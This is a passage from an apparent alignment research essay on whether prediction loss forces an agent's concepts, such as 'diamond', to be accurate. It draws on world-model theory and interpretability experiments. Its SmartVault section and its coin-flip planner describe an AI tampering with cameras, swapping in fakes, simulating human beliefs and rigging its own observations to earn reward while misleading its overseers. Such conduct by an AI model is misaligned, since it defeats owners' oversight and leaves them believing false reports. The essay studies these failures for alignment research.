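It also measures success by a reward calculated from the observations. A tray of zirconia that looks like diamonds earns the same reward as a tray of diamonds, so a nearly optimal plan could fill the tray with zirconia. The result is useful to an owner who wants certain observations, but one who wants diamonds must also assume that the reward depends on composition.

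### Training on frames, encodings or rewards

Many world models don't predict raw frames. In the preprint survey *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) arranges world models on a scale from reconstructing pixels to predicting only what bears on reward or on cause and effect. The choice of objective changes which mistakes about a stone go unpenalized.

Joint-embedding models predict their own future latent values. One example is LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), whose imagined grasps Sommer and Schilling had to correct. Its encoder turns each frame into a vector z, and its predictor computes the next vector, ẑ, from recent vectors and actions. The prediction loss is the squared distance between ẑ and the encoding z of the frame that arrives.

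This loss scores latent values directly, but it doesn't provide what premise 2 needs, because the model's own encoder supplies the value that counts as correct. If the encoder turns a tray of zirconia into the same vector as a tray of diamonds, the predictor can get zero error by outputting that vector.

In the extreme case, the encoder turns every frame into the same vector, so the model predicts perfectly but is useless. Researchers call this collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it by adding a second term to the loss that pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. They project the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and test whether each set of projections follows a bell curve, a test that a constant encoding fails.

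The second term forces the encodings to vary, but doesn't determine which features of the scene they vary with. An encoder could spread the frames out by lighting and by the position of the stones, and leave out the reading on the scale. Maes and colleagues point out that the prediction loss favours encodings that are easy to predict. Failed assays are hard to predict for a model that mistakes the stones for diamonds, so the encoder could lower the loss by giving passes and failures the same vector. If the model had to predict the frame itself, getting the assayer's display wrong would still increase its loss.

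The planner can't use information that the encoder leaves out. LeWorldModel's planner receives a picture of the goal, encodes it, and searches for actions whose predicted final vector is as close as possible to that encoding. If the picture shows a tray of diamonds, and a tray of zirconia has the same encoding, the planner will treat the zirconia as a perfect match.

At the other end of Kim's scale are models that predict only reward and value. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this approach an exact definition. For a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a function v that assigns values to states, a model predicts the average of

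immediate reward + γ × v(next state),

where γ is the discount on the future. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if these predictions agree for every member of both sets. Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle lies behind several successful systems, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games by planning with a learned model.

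This freedom can be very large. With ten states and two actions, the table of transition probabilities has 180 independent entries. Matching the true environment for two sufficiently different policies and five independent value functions may leave up to 100 dimensions free. Matching it for ten such functions leaves none, so the model must be exactly right. Grimm and colleagues prove in general that the freedom shrinks as policies and functions are added, but they assume a fixed way of telling states apart. If the states are camera frames, adding value functions will not reveal a property that the frames don't show.

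For the diamond agent, the effect depends on who supplies the reward. If buyers pay the same for both kinds of stone, the model can merge them even when the camera shows a difference, because the difference doesn't affect value. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents this ability to ignore what is irrelevant to the task as the appeal of the approach. If the honest jeweller pays only for real diamonds, the model has to separate the stones, however small the visible difference.

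In that second case, training on value can improve the concept more than training on frames. Grimm and colleagues prove that when a model is too small to represent everything, the version that predicts transitions best may get values wrong even though another version of the same size gets them exactly right. If a small model trained on frames can't represent both the shadows in the tray and a distinction that reduces its loss by 0.046 nats a stone, it may well represent the shadows. But the advantage of training on value comes entirely from the jeweller's payments, which carry information about D, the feature of the world that the owner cares about, and an agent that scores itself with its own concept receives no such payments.

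| What the model predicts | What training compares it with | Which errors about a stone cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The next frame | The frame that arrives | Those that never change a predicted frame |
| Its own encoding of the next frame | Its encoding of the frame that arrives | Those that never change a predicted encoding |
| Reward and value | The rewards that arrive | Those that never change a predicted reward or value |

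Kim states as a proposition that a latent state can be good enough to predict future observations without being good enough to choose actions, unless it also preserves the distinctions that affect reward. In one ideal case, the latent state is enough for both. If it is the exact probability distribution over hidden states given the history, and the agent knows how those states change, what observations they produce and what reward they earn, the agent can compute the best action for any reward defined on them. Such an agent would know how likely each stone is to be a diamond. But it would have to know from the start how a stone's composition relates to its appearance, and prediction loss was meant to provide that knowledge.

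### Recovering the variables behind the data

Even if the agent's instruments recorded every property of a stone, predicting their readings would not determine which latent variable stands for which property. The classic result comes from independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering unseen sources from their mixtures, such as separate voices from recordings of a crowded room. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that the sources generally cannot be identified if the mixing can be any nonlinear function. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) explains why. Some reversible transformation turns the true variables into independent variables that each follow a standard bell curve. Rotating these changes their values but not their joint distribution. Undoing the first transformation then gives new variables that have the same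 distribution as the true ones and fit the data equally well.

Suppose each stone's hardness and size are independent, each follows a standard bell curve, and the instruments record both. One model stores these two quantities. Another stores (hardness + size)/√2 and (hardness − size)/√2, which are also independent and follow the same bell curve. It recovers hardness and size from them to make predictions. The two models make identical predictions. But if someone assumes that each model's first variable is hardness, and calls a stone hard when that variable is above average, the two models will give different labels for a quarter of all stones.

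This problem is milder than the one with the camera, because the second model still contains all the information about hardness. Adding its two variables and dividing by √2 recovers it, and someone with a few stones of known hardness could find that combination. The result shows only that predictive accuracy doesn't identify the combination, so a planner can't safely assume that a latent variable in a good predictor has the intended meaning.

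Solutions that fit the data equally well can differ in complexity, and Zhang and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to favour simple ones. To analyse this tendency, they treat all quantities as strings of bits. Any function of bits can be written as a sum of products of those bits, and they measure its complexity by its degree, which is the largest number of bits in any one product.

For a single task, they find that computing the answer directly from the data is never more complex than going through a representation of the hidden variables. When many tasks share that representation, using it becomes less complex overall once the total reduction in degree across the tasks exceeds the square of the number of hidden bits. With 20 hidden bits, the total reduction would have to exceed 400. Under some further assumptions about the tasks and the model, they prove that a preference for low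 degree recovers the hidden variables.

This result fits the optimist's point that a useful concept helps with several predictions. A model that has to predict weight, hardness and price from the same stones gains more from a "diamond" variable than a model that predicts only one of them. But the proof assumes that the data are a reversible function of the hidden variables, so no two different states of the world produce the same data. It therefore doesn't cover a camera too coarse to tell zirconia from diamond. Zhang and colleagues also report that recovery of the hidden variables is sensitive to the model's architecture. Work on natural latents reaches similar conclusions from different assumptions.

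### A vault whose camera shows a diamond

The best-known example of a correct prediction with a wrong verdict also involves a diamond. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with machinery so complicated that its owners need an AI to operate it. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge whether such footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

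Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. The predicted footage looks perfect and turns out to be accurate. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor in some sense "knows" about the camera tampering, since it could hardly predict the sabotaged camera's footage otherwise.

In the terms used for the diamond agent, the target is overbroad. The world model represents the theft correctly, but the score depends only on the footage, which is the same with or without a theft.

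The argument that the predictor knows what really happened is stronger for some plans than for others. If a plan involves cutting the camera's cable and feeding in a recording, the predictor has to represent the recording to predict the next frames correctly. If the plan involves swapping the diamond for a good fake, a cruder predictor might have learned only that such plans end with a diamond on the screen. It would predict the footage correctly without representing the swap, and its error would be mistaking the fake for the real diamond.

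Christiano and colleagues look for a way to use the predictor's knowledge. They consider training an additional part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply correct answers only for simple situations, so the reporter has to carry what it learns over to complicated ones. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

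- The direct translator converts the predictor's own variables into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, for instance, this reporter looks for the diamond among those positions.
- The human simulator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person would believe after watching it.

In simple situations, people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ when a plan is clever enough to fool people. If the training data contain any human mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. So a loss on answers, like a loss on frames, doesn't fully determine what the model learns.

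More cameras and other sensors would narrow this freedom. Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all the sensors together. They look for any case in which a training strategy could fail, so they don't claim that training would usually produce the human simulator. They say only that it isn't obvious which of the two gradient descent would find.

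### Whether every real difference shows up eventually

An optimist could object that these examples end too soon. On this view, every physical difference between diamond and zirconia affects what later happens to a stone, since a difference with no effects would hardly count as physical. If the agent keeps observing for long enough, some observation will therefore depend on what the stone is made of, and the mistake will then increase the loss.

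Liu and colleagues prove a theorem that supports part of this. They extend the revealing condition from single observations to sequences of m observations, with the agent's actions in between. If such sequences distinguish any two mixtures of hidden states, an agent can learn a nearly optimal plan from a limited amount of data, even when no single observation distinguishes them. To get that data, their algorithm repeatedly follows its current plan for part of the way and then acts at random, so that differences between hidden states can show up in the observations.

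However, the amount of data in the theorem grows exponentially with m, and Liu and colleagues prove that in some problems it must. If the agent has ten possible actions and a difference takes seven observations to emerge, the agent may need on the order of a million attempts.

They illustrate the difficulty with a combination lock. At every step the hidden state is either good or bad, and the agent's observations are the same in both until the last step. The state stays good only if the agent chooses the one right action each time. The difference does eventually show up in an observation, as the objection says. But until the agent happens on the whole combination, every attempt ends the same way, so it can only try another sequence.

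The objection also confuses what an observation could reveal with what the training data contain. The loss includes only observations that the agent receives while it is still learning. If a collector buys the zirconia and locks it in a safe, the stone's density still affects the load on the shelf, for example, but the agent observes no such effects. A scratch test would identify the stone, but the planner may have no reason to perform one.

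The objection holds for a misidentified stone when the difference shows up soon, in the agent's own data, and without an unlikely sequence of actions. Many properties of ordinary objects meet these conditions. The objection doesn't help when the target is too broad.

### Whether misrepresentation is prediction error

Some philosophers of mind would defend premise 2 more radically, by treating misrepresentation as a form of prediction error. The idea comes from Jakob Hohwy's 2013 book *The Predictive Mind*, which sets out the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error. Hohwy proposes, according to Kiefer's (2014) summary in the blog post *Chapter 8*, that a misperception lowers prediction error in the short term but makes it harder to keep low in the long term.

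Hohwy's example is someone who sees a dog in a field at night and takes it for a sheep. "Sheep" explains the dim shape well enough, but it leads to wrong expectations later about where the sheep and the dog are. The proposal is an answer to the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about why this counts as a wrong use of the concept "sheep" and not as a correct use of the concept "sheep or dog at night". The same problem arises for the agent, which could be described as misapplying "diamond" or as correctly applying "diamond or zirconia".

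Kiefer and Hohwy developed the view in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (2018). Their best argument for it concerns models that use one category where the world has two. A model with a single category for dogs and sheep has to fit one distribution to the sizes of both animals, so it predicts the size of either less well than a model that separates them. Similarly, a model with a single category for diamond and zirconia, and no finer distinctions within it, would predict a density between the two and be wrong about both. On this view, an overbroad category describes the world's structure poorly, which leads to avoidable prediction error in the long run.

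Prediction error works well for correcting categories that the model uses to make predictions, but not for correcting an overbroad target that the planner computes from finer categories.

Kiefer and Hohwy also offer two ways to measure misrepresentation. The first compares the model with the facts, which only an outside observer could do. The second is available to the system itself, and is the KL divergence between the system's quick estimate of what caused its input and the answer that its own model implies. Like LeWorldModel's loss, the second measure compares one part of a model with another, and it can be zero when both parts are wrong about the world. Kiefer and Hohwy expect the second measure to follow the first over time, because the world keeps supplying the input. They accept that two different sets of causes could in principle produce the same input, but consider the chance negligible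 in real cases.

That may be a fair estimate for ordinary perception, but it is less reliable for a planner, because a wide search tends to find the rare exceptions.

Kiefer raises a difficulty for Hohwy's original proposal. A single misperception might never lead to any prediction error, because the walker might go home and never think of the field again. He suggests that a misperception could instead be an inference that raises the risk of future error. In the comments under the post, Hohwy is tempted to say that misrepresentation occurs when it would, or may, impair prediction. He adds that the distinction between actual and merely possible error still needs much work.

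With this amendment, the definition classifies the lookalikes correctly. The agent misrepresents its zirconia because an assay would have produced an error. But training uses only errors that actually occur. If nobody assays a zirconia, it adds nothing to the loss, so premise 2 fails for that stone even though the definition counts it as misrepresented.

If we keep the stricter definition, on which only actual error counts, an agent whose stones never go to the assayer would have a concept that is never wrong. Premise 2 would then be true, but only because the concept would no longer stand for diamond. It would stand for anything the agent's observations don't distinguish from diamond, and that kind of accuracy wouldn't help an owner who wanted diamonds.

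Kirchhoff and Robertson argue in *Enactivism and predictive processing* that the KL divergence measures information and isn't sufficient as a measure of what a state represents. The diamond agent gives their objection some support, because the divergence between two models' distributions over frames can be zero even when one model's variable means "diamond" and the other's means "zirconia".

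## Conditions under which a wrong concept must cause wrong predictions

The diamond agent can be wrong without noticing because it has little evidence about each stone. Its camera is coarse, and few of its stones reach the assayer. Most ordinary concepts have far more evidence behind them. If the agent also had a scale and a heat probe, and used "diamond" to predict prices and buyers' complaints, it would be more likely to notice a mistaken concept. Several theorems could turn this reasoning into a defence of premise 2, the claim that an error in the target concept causes some wrong prediction.

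### Two readings with one explanation

Suppose half of the clear stones the agent comes across are diamonds and half are zirconia. The scale shows only whether a stone is light or heavy for its size, and the probe shows only whether it conducts heat well. Diamonds are light and conduct heat well, while zirconia is heavy and conducts heat poorly.

Suppose the agent's world model has a single latent value, "clear stone", for both kinds, and treats the two readings as independent once it knows that a stone is clear. Its best prediction gives each of the four combinations of readings a probability of 25%, although only two ever occur, so its loss is 1.39 nats per stone. A model with separate values for diamond and zirconia gives the two real combinations 50% each, and its loss is 0.69 nats. The difference is fifteen times the loss from mistaking a lookalike for a diamond when the assayer tested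 one stone in a hundred. The model can't remove this difference by adjusting its probabilities; it has to distinguish the two kinds.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a general result of this sort. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. The answer uses two conditions:

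- **Mediation:** given the value of the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Everything that one observation reveals about the other passes through the latent variable.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For the clear stones, "diamond or zirconia" is one. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is another. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give you almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

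The central theorem is that if one latent variable, Λ, satisfies mediation, and another, Λ′, satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. The reason is that X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about Λ′, so they share it, and whatever they share has to pass through Λ. Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for that. Let ε_med be the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which mediation holds exactly, and let ε_red be the uncertainty about Λ′ that can remain after seeing only one of the observations. Then

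uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is therefore a function of any latent variable with which Bob could explain the link between the observations. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, and either one trivially satisfies mediation. To be a function of either choice, Alice's latent variable must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

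The contrapositive of the theorem supports premise 2. If "diamond" is a natural latent over the readings and can't be computed from the agent's latent variables, then either the agent's predictions are wrong or its latent variables don't fully explain the link between the readings. In the second case, a model that relies on those latent variables to connect the readings will have higher prediction error, as the "clear stone" model does.

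The theorem guarantees that someone could compute a better target from the model's latent variables, but it gives no reason for the planner to switch to that target. An agent might represent the scale reading, the probe reading and the kind of stone perfectly and still score its plans by clarity and brilliance. The guarantee therefore helps with a misidentified stone but not with an overbroad target.

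Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observations X₁ and X₂. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate.

### A planner that sets the coin flips

The approximation is easy to measure for a coin that comes up heads 70% of the time and is flipped 100 times. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. Redundancy holds roughly, because either half of the flips gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 0.065. Treating all 100 flips as separate observations would give a much worse bound, because a single flip provides very little information about the bias.

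Now suppose a planner aims for a high estimated bias and lays the coin heads up for the first 50 "flips", which the model still treats as real. If the model started with a uniform prior over the bias, it now gives heads a probability of 51/52. The remaining 50 flips are real, and about 15 of them come up tails. If the next flip is tails, the model's loss on that flip is about 4 nats. If one coin had produced all 100 results, the chance of all 15 tails falling in the second half would be about 9 in a million. The wrong estimate causes wrong predictions, as premise 2 requires.

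The planner could also interfere less. If it sets 39 of the first 50 flips to heads, the estimated bias from that half is 0.78, which differs from the other half's estimate by 0.08. That gap could easily be due to chance, because the difference between two halves without interference has a standard error of about 0.09. Using 10,000 flips would make the standard errors a tenth as large, so a gap of 0.08 would reveal the interference.

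But more flips don't help if the planner sets them all to heads. Both halves then give an estimated bias of nearly 1, and the model correctly predicts heads every time, even though the coin's bias is still 70%. The halves agree as well as before, but because of the planner's decision rather than the coin. The theorem still holds, because it is relative to a distribution of observations, and the planner has changed that distribution so that the natural latent is now something other than the coin's bias.

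The planner also scores higher in this case, where the wrong concept causes no prediction errors. The model's final estimate of the bias is about 0.84 if the planner sets half the flips and 0.99 if it sets all of them. A planner that can set flips with little effort will set them all because that raises its score, even if it has no goal of hiding anything.

Moissanite can mislead an agent that identifies diamonds with a heat probe and a scale. It passes many heat probes, and it is just under a tenth less dense than diamond, so a scale that shows only "light" or "heavy" groups it with the diamonds. If the training data contained no moissanite, the two readings did identify diamonds there. Once a furnace makes moissanite, the readings still agree, but both are misleading. A more precise scale would distinguish it from diamond. In general, checking several signs protects a concept as long as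 at least one of them stays tied to the real feature in the states the planner chooses.

The approximation terms are also a weakness, because they are averages. In Wentworth and Lorell's coin example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. All biases are equally likely beforehand. After seeing one batch, she has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other, and the theorem then limits the uncertainty given the coin's true bias to about 0.12 bits.

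Carol's uncertainty is small on average but very unevenly spread. Most of it comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, on which the two batches often disagree. Suppose a planner wants coins that count as "mostly heads", and bending a coin further takes more effort. It will bend each coin just past the boundary, so nearly all of its coins will fall in the small region where the concept is least reliable. The average over all possible coins is therefore a poor guide to Carol's uncertainty about the planner's coins.

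Rare exceptions have the same effect. If the readings give the wrong answer on a yes-or-no concept for one stone in 10,000, the remaining uncertainty is only about 0.0015 bits per stone. But a planner that can manufacture the exceptional kind of stone may make only that kind.

### A concept with many uses

The optimist also argues that a useful concept feeds many predictions, so an error in the concept will show up in at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues showed that the benefits of a shared representation outweigh its overhead once enough tasks use it. They also proved which representation a preference for simplicity selects.

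Their hidden variables take the values +1 and −1. Let a be +1 for a hard stone and b be +1 for a clear one. One network stores a and b. Another stores a and the product ab, which is +1 when the stone is both hard and clear, or neither. The networks have the same information, since multiplying a by ab gives back b, but they differ in which questions are easy. Finding whether the stone is clear takes one variable in the first network and a product of two in the second. The reverse is true for finding whether its hardness matches its clarity.

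If training draws its tasks evenly from all possible ones, these differences cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as the number of tasks grows, every representation that keeps all the information ends up with the same average complexity. A preference for simplicity therefore does not favour the true variables over scrambled ones.

The tie breaks if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables come up more often. Suppose each task is generated by randomly choosing a maximum number of variables that may be multiplied together, then randomly choosing a task within that maximum. Every possible maximum has a nonzero probability. As the number of tasks approaches infinity, the simplest network that solves them all stores each true variable separately. It may reorder the variables and reverse some of their signs, so "hard" might appear as "not hard" in the seventh place. But it won't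 store scrambled pairs such as a and ab instead of a and b, which predictive accuracy alone could not rule out.

The proof depends on three strong assumptions: training finds the simplest solution exactly, the data are a reversible function of the hidden variables, and the answer to some tasks is simply the value of a hidden variable. Zhang and colleagues call the last assumption a limitation, though they note that the required probability of such tasks becomes tiny when there are many variables, and they conjecture that in many settings the proof could do without them. For the diamond agent, such a task would amount to the honest jeweller occasionally telling it what a stone really is, and prediction error was supposed to replace that information.

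The theorem also assumes that every combination of hidden values occurs in training, which is a problem for the argument about the planner's unusual states. If every brilliant stone in the data was a diamond and every dull one was gravel, then the data contained only two of the four possible combinations of "brilliant" and "diamond". The furnace can produce one of the missing combinations, a brilliant stone that is not a diamond. Twenty binary hidden variables have about a million combinations, and a wide search may well reach some that no data set contained.

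Zhang and colleagues have a result about unfamiliar combinations of hidden variables. Suppose a network trains only on examples in which at most a certain number of the hidden variables are −1, and then has to handle every combination. For some tasks that depend on the product of several variables, where the right answers are +1 and −1, the simplest solution that works directly from the data fits the training examples perfectly but does worse across all combinations than answering 0 every time. A network that uses the true hidden variables makes no errors. This supports the hope that accurate concepts carry over to strange states, but it assumes that the network has recovered the variables, and the proof of recovery assumed that training covered every combination.

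Their experiments show that extrapolation can depend heavily on the network's design. Standard networks built from piecewise linear units fitted quadratic and cubic curves within the training range but went badly wrong outside it. Replacing half of the units in each layer with ones that compute x or x² greatly improved the extrapolation. The same change helped a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predict how objects move at unfamiliar speeds and sizes. Both versions had almost no error in training, so no one could have used that error to tell which one to trust. Experiments with simulated orbits and taxi routes raise similar doubts about what accurate predictors have learned.

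Search also weakens the protection that comes from using a concept for many predictions. Suppose a concept supports five predictions, and a random material that isn't diamond satisfies each with a probability of one in ten, independently of the rest. Only one such material in 100,000 satisfies all five, so a collector would be unlikely to meet one. A planner that can simulate a million materials would find about ten, and all five predictions would hold for each of them even though none is diamond.

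### What success at long tasks requires

A third defence is that an agent that keeps achieving difficult goals must know something about how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for agents that choose actions to reach a given goal. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

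Take any state and action, and let P be the true probability that a particular next state follows. The theorem says that the agent's choices alone are enough to estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. Suppose a furnace operator chooses between two bets on the next 100 firings, "at most 60 flawless stones" and "more than 60", and is then offered the same choice with other thresholds. If the operator is competent, we can infer how often the furnace succeeds from the threshold at which they switch bets, without knowing what they are thinking.

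| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 10% | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 90% | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 90% | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 10% | 0.0047 |

Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 10,001 steps must still have fairly accurate knowledge of common transitions. For the rare transition in the last row, however, the possible error is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the agent knows about a strange stone the furnace produces once in a thousand firings. It also doesn't imply that an agent pursuing only immediate results has any model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals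 gives no information about the transition probabilities.

An experiment tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The extracted model's average error still fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at roughly the rate expected from the theorem. Agents that fail completely at some goals may therefore still contain good models, at least in a small environment.

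The main difficulty for premise 2 is that the theorem assumes the agent observes the full state of its environment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it couldn't. If the diamond agent's states are camera frames, its success at goals that take many steps shows that it has learned which frames follow which. A model that uses one concept for both diamond and zirconia could still predict those frames accurately.

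If the states include the composition of each stone, the conclusion is stronger but harder to use. The goal "a diamond in the tray" is now achieved only when the stone is a diamond. An agent that fills the tray with zirconia fails at this goal, so it doesn't meet the assumption of competence and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Someone would have to check the stones to know that the assumption is true. Competence at goals that are easy to verify, such as selling stones or cutting glass with them, would be evidence about the parts of the model that those goals use.

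The theorem has an advantage off-distribution because it covers every state in the environment, including unusual ones, as long as the agent is competent at the relevant goals there. In practice, people measure competence on tasks they have thought of, and an agent that performs well on those may do badly in states that only its own search would find. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but an agent that has sold the mine may be unable to return to the states it could reach before the sale.

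Even an optimal agent in a fully observed world can lack knowledge that matters when features that usually occur together no longer do. Richens and colleagues note that if one part of the state causes another within the same step, the transition probabilities generally fit either direction of causation. An agent could achieve every goal without knowing whether a stone's composition makes it brilliant or the reverse. They contrast this with Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that any agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changed environments must have learned a causal model. A planner that is about to separate brilliance from composition needs such causal knowledge, but the earlier theorem also assumes that the agent succeeds, in this case in the changed environments.

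### Whether a strong predictor would use human concepts

All of this may be irrelevant if a powerful predictor does not need concepts like "diamond". According to Wentworth's slides, the natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are natural abstractions, or summaries of what matters at a distance, and that many different kinds of mind converge on about the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell cite several reasons to expect convergence. Babies learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have identified most of the candidates for its meaning before they heard it. Researchers also find what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and have had some success in merging separate networks.

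In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this hypothesis is his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He quotes item 33 of Yudkowsky's list *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky claims that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use. Wentworth thinks this view has perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right. If it is, he says, a 99% probability of doom seems reasonable to him, because nobody could reliably translate a human goal into the AI's internal language.

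Yudkowsky's reply is less sweeping than item 33. He expects some overlap in the parts of an AI's model that serve only to predict nature, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts that concern possible actions, and the least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one of these. An AI might instead have several categories, based on how easily it can understand things with its various methods. He considers human values heavily reflective.

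On this view "diamond" is among the safer concepts, at least when composition defines it. But it can be hard to tell which concepts are reflective. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, someone gave apples, gluons and marriage as examples of concepts that aren't, and Martin Randall disagreed about marriage. After a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say that the couple had never been married, while Randall would say that they had, because people give different weight to law and religion. Whether a laboratory-grown stone counts as a proper diamond may similarly depend on its owner.

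Wentworth illustrates how a capable AI could do without human concepts by describing one that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. It could pass a physics exam by simulating the person who marks the exam. Like the molecule-by-molecule simulation in *Alignment By Default*, its model contains people and their ideas, but the AI doesn't use those ideas in its own reasoning.

The natural latents theorem applies even to this extreme case. The complete quantum state of a stone and the instruments accounts for any link between the readings of the scale and the probe, so if "diamond" is a natural latent over those readings, it is a function of that state. But the theorem doesn't limit how long or complicated the function is. Wentworth says the realistic worry is that a translation exists but is very long in the AI's internal language, so installing it would take great precision. An error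 in such a translation would not affect the AI's predictions, because they come from the fields.

One participant in the discussion suggests that the AI could match its concepts to people's by predicting their answers. For example, it could define "the company" as whatever a person would say is part of the company if asked. Another replies that this works while there is a person there to predict, because a wrong prediction then produces an error. Once the AI acts where nobody is checking, "would a human accept this?" no longer refers to a real event, so a wrong answer produces no prediction error. The AI has to rely on whatever proxy it learned for people's answers. The proxy matched those answers in training, but in an alien set of concepts it may extend to new cases in ways that no person would. A third participant thinks that it should be possible for a person always to be present, which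 would restore the errors but require people to supervise everything the AI does.

A different objection is that an AI with wholly foreign concepts could not learn from human science. If it can't understand what people want, the commenter argues, it can't understand their books about electrons either, so it would have to rediscover physics by slow experiment. This is persuasive against an AI that shares no concepts with people, but less so against the quantum-field predictor, which already has better physics than the books.

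That predictor is possible only with unlimited computing power, and much of the case for natural latents depends on the predictor having limited resources. Wentworth and Lorell note that a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the link between two observations, so a system that has to compress the information it uses for prediction will tend to store it. For example, "diamond" is a very short summary of how a stone will behave on a scale, under a probe and against glass. The argument is weaker for concepts whose boundaries depend on the people who use them, because an AI that predicts those people has to track both how they apply a word and what the word applies to.

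Yudkowsky suspects that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether anyone can reliably make an AI pursue a concept, even when the AI has a good version of it. Wentworth answers that they probably agree on that. He doesn't expect ordinary training to aim an AI at a chosen concept either, and he gives retargeting the search as an example of a method he hopes might work.

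## What trained networks show about prediction and internal accuracy

The theorems describe idealised learners, and real networks may behave differently. To measure how accurate a network's concepts are, researchers have to know the truth about what it is predicting. Many therefore use simulations and board games, where they know the whole state.

### Orbits, taxi routes and Othello

Johannes Kepler could predict the orbits of the planets before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions of the sun and planets from their earlier positions, given at regular intervals. In solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted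 for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network a little further to output this force. In one test, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and the network's predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test, with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the network's outputs. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

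A lack of information about mass does not seem to explain the network's errors about force. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network can predict positions well without representing that mass, even though the force depends on it. But the larger test also supplied the true force at two moments in each test orbit. A model with the right law could have used these to work out the force elsewhere in the orbit, because only the distance changes. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, and its formula was wrong too.

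The orbit experiment isn't quite an example of a silent error, because the network didn't need a value for the force to predict positions, and it gave wrong values only once the researchers trained it to output force values. But an owner could create a target concept the same way, by labelling a few hundred stones and training the network to reproduce the labels. The experiment shows that a concept added this way can fail on unlabelled cases even when the network predicts observations almost perfectly.

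Three of the four researchers had reported a similar mismatch in 2024, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their directions contained streets that don't exist. Their routes also got worse when the researchers forced detours.

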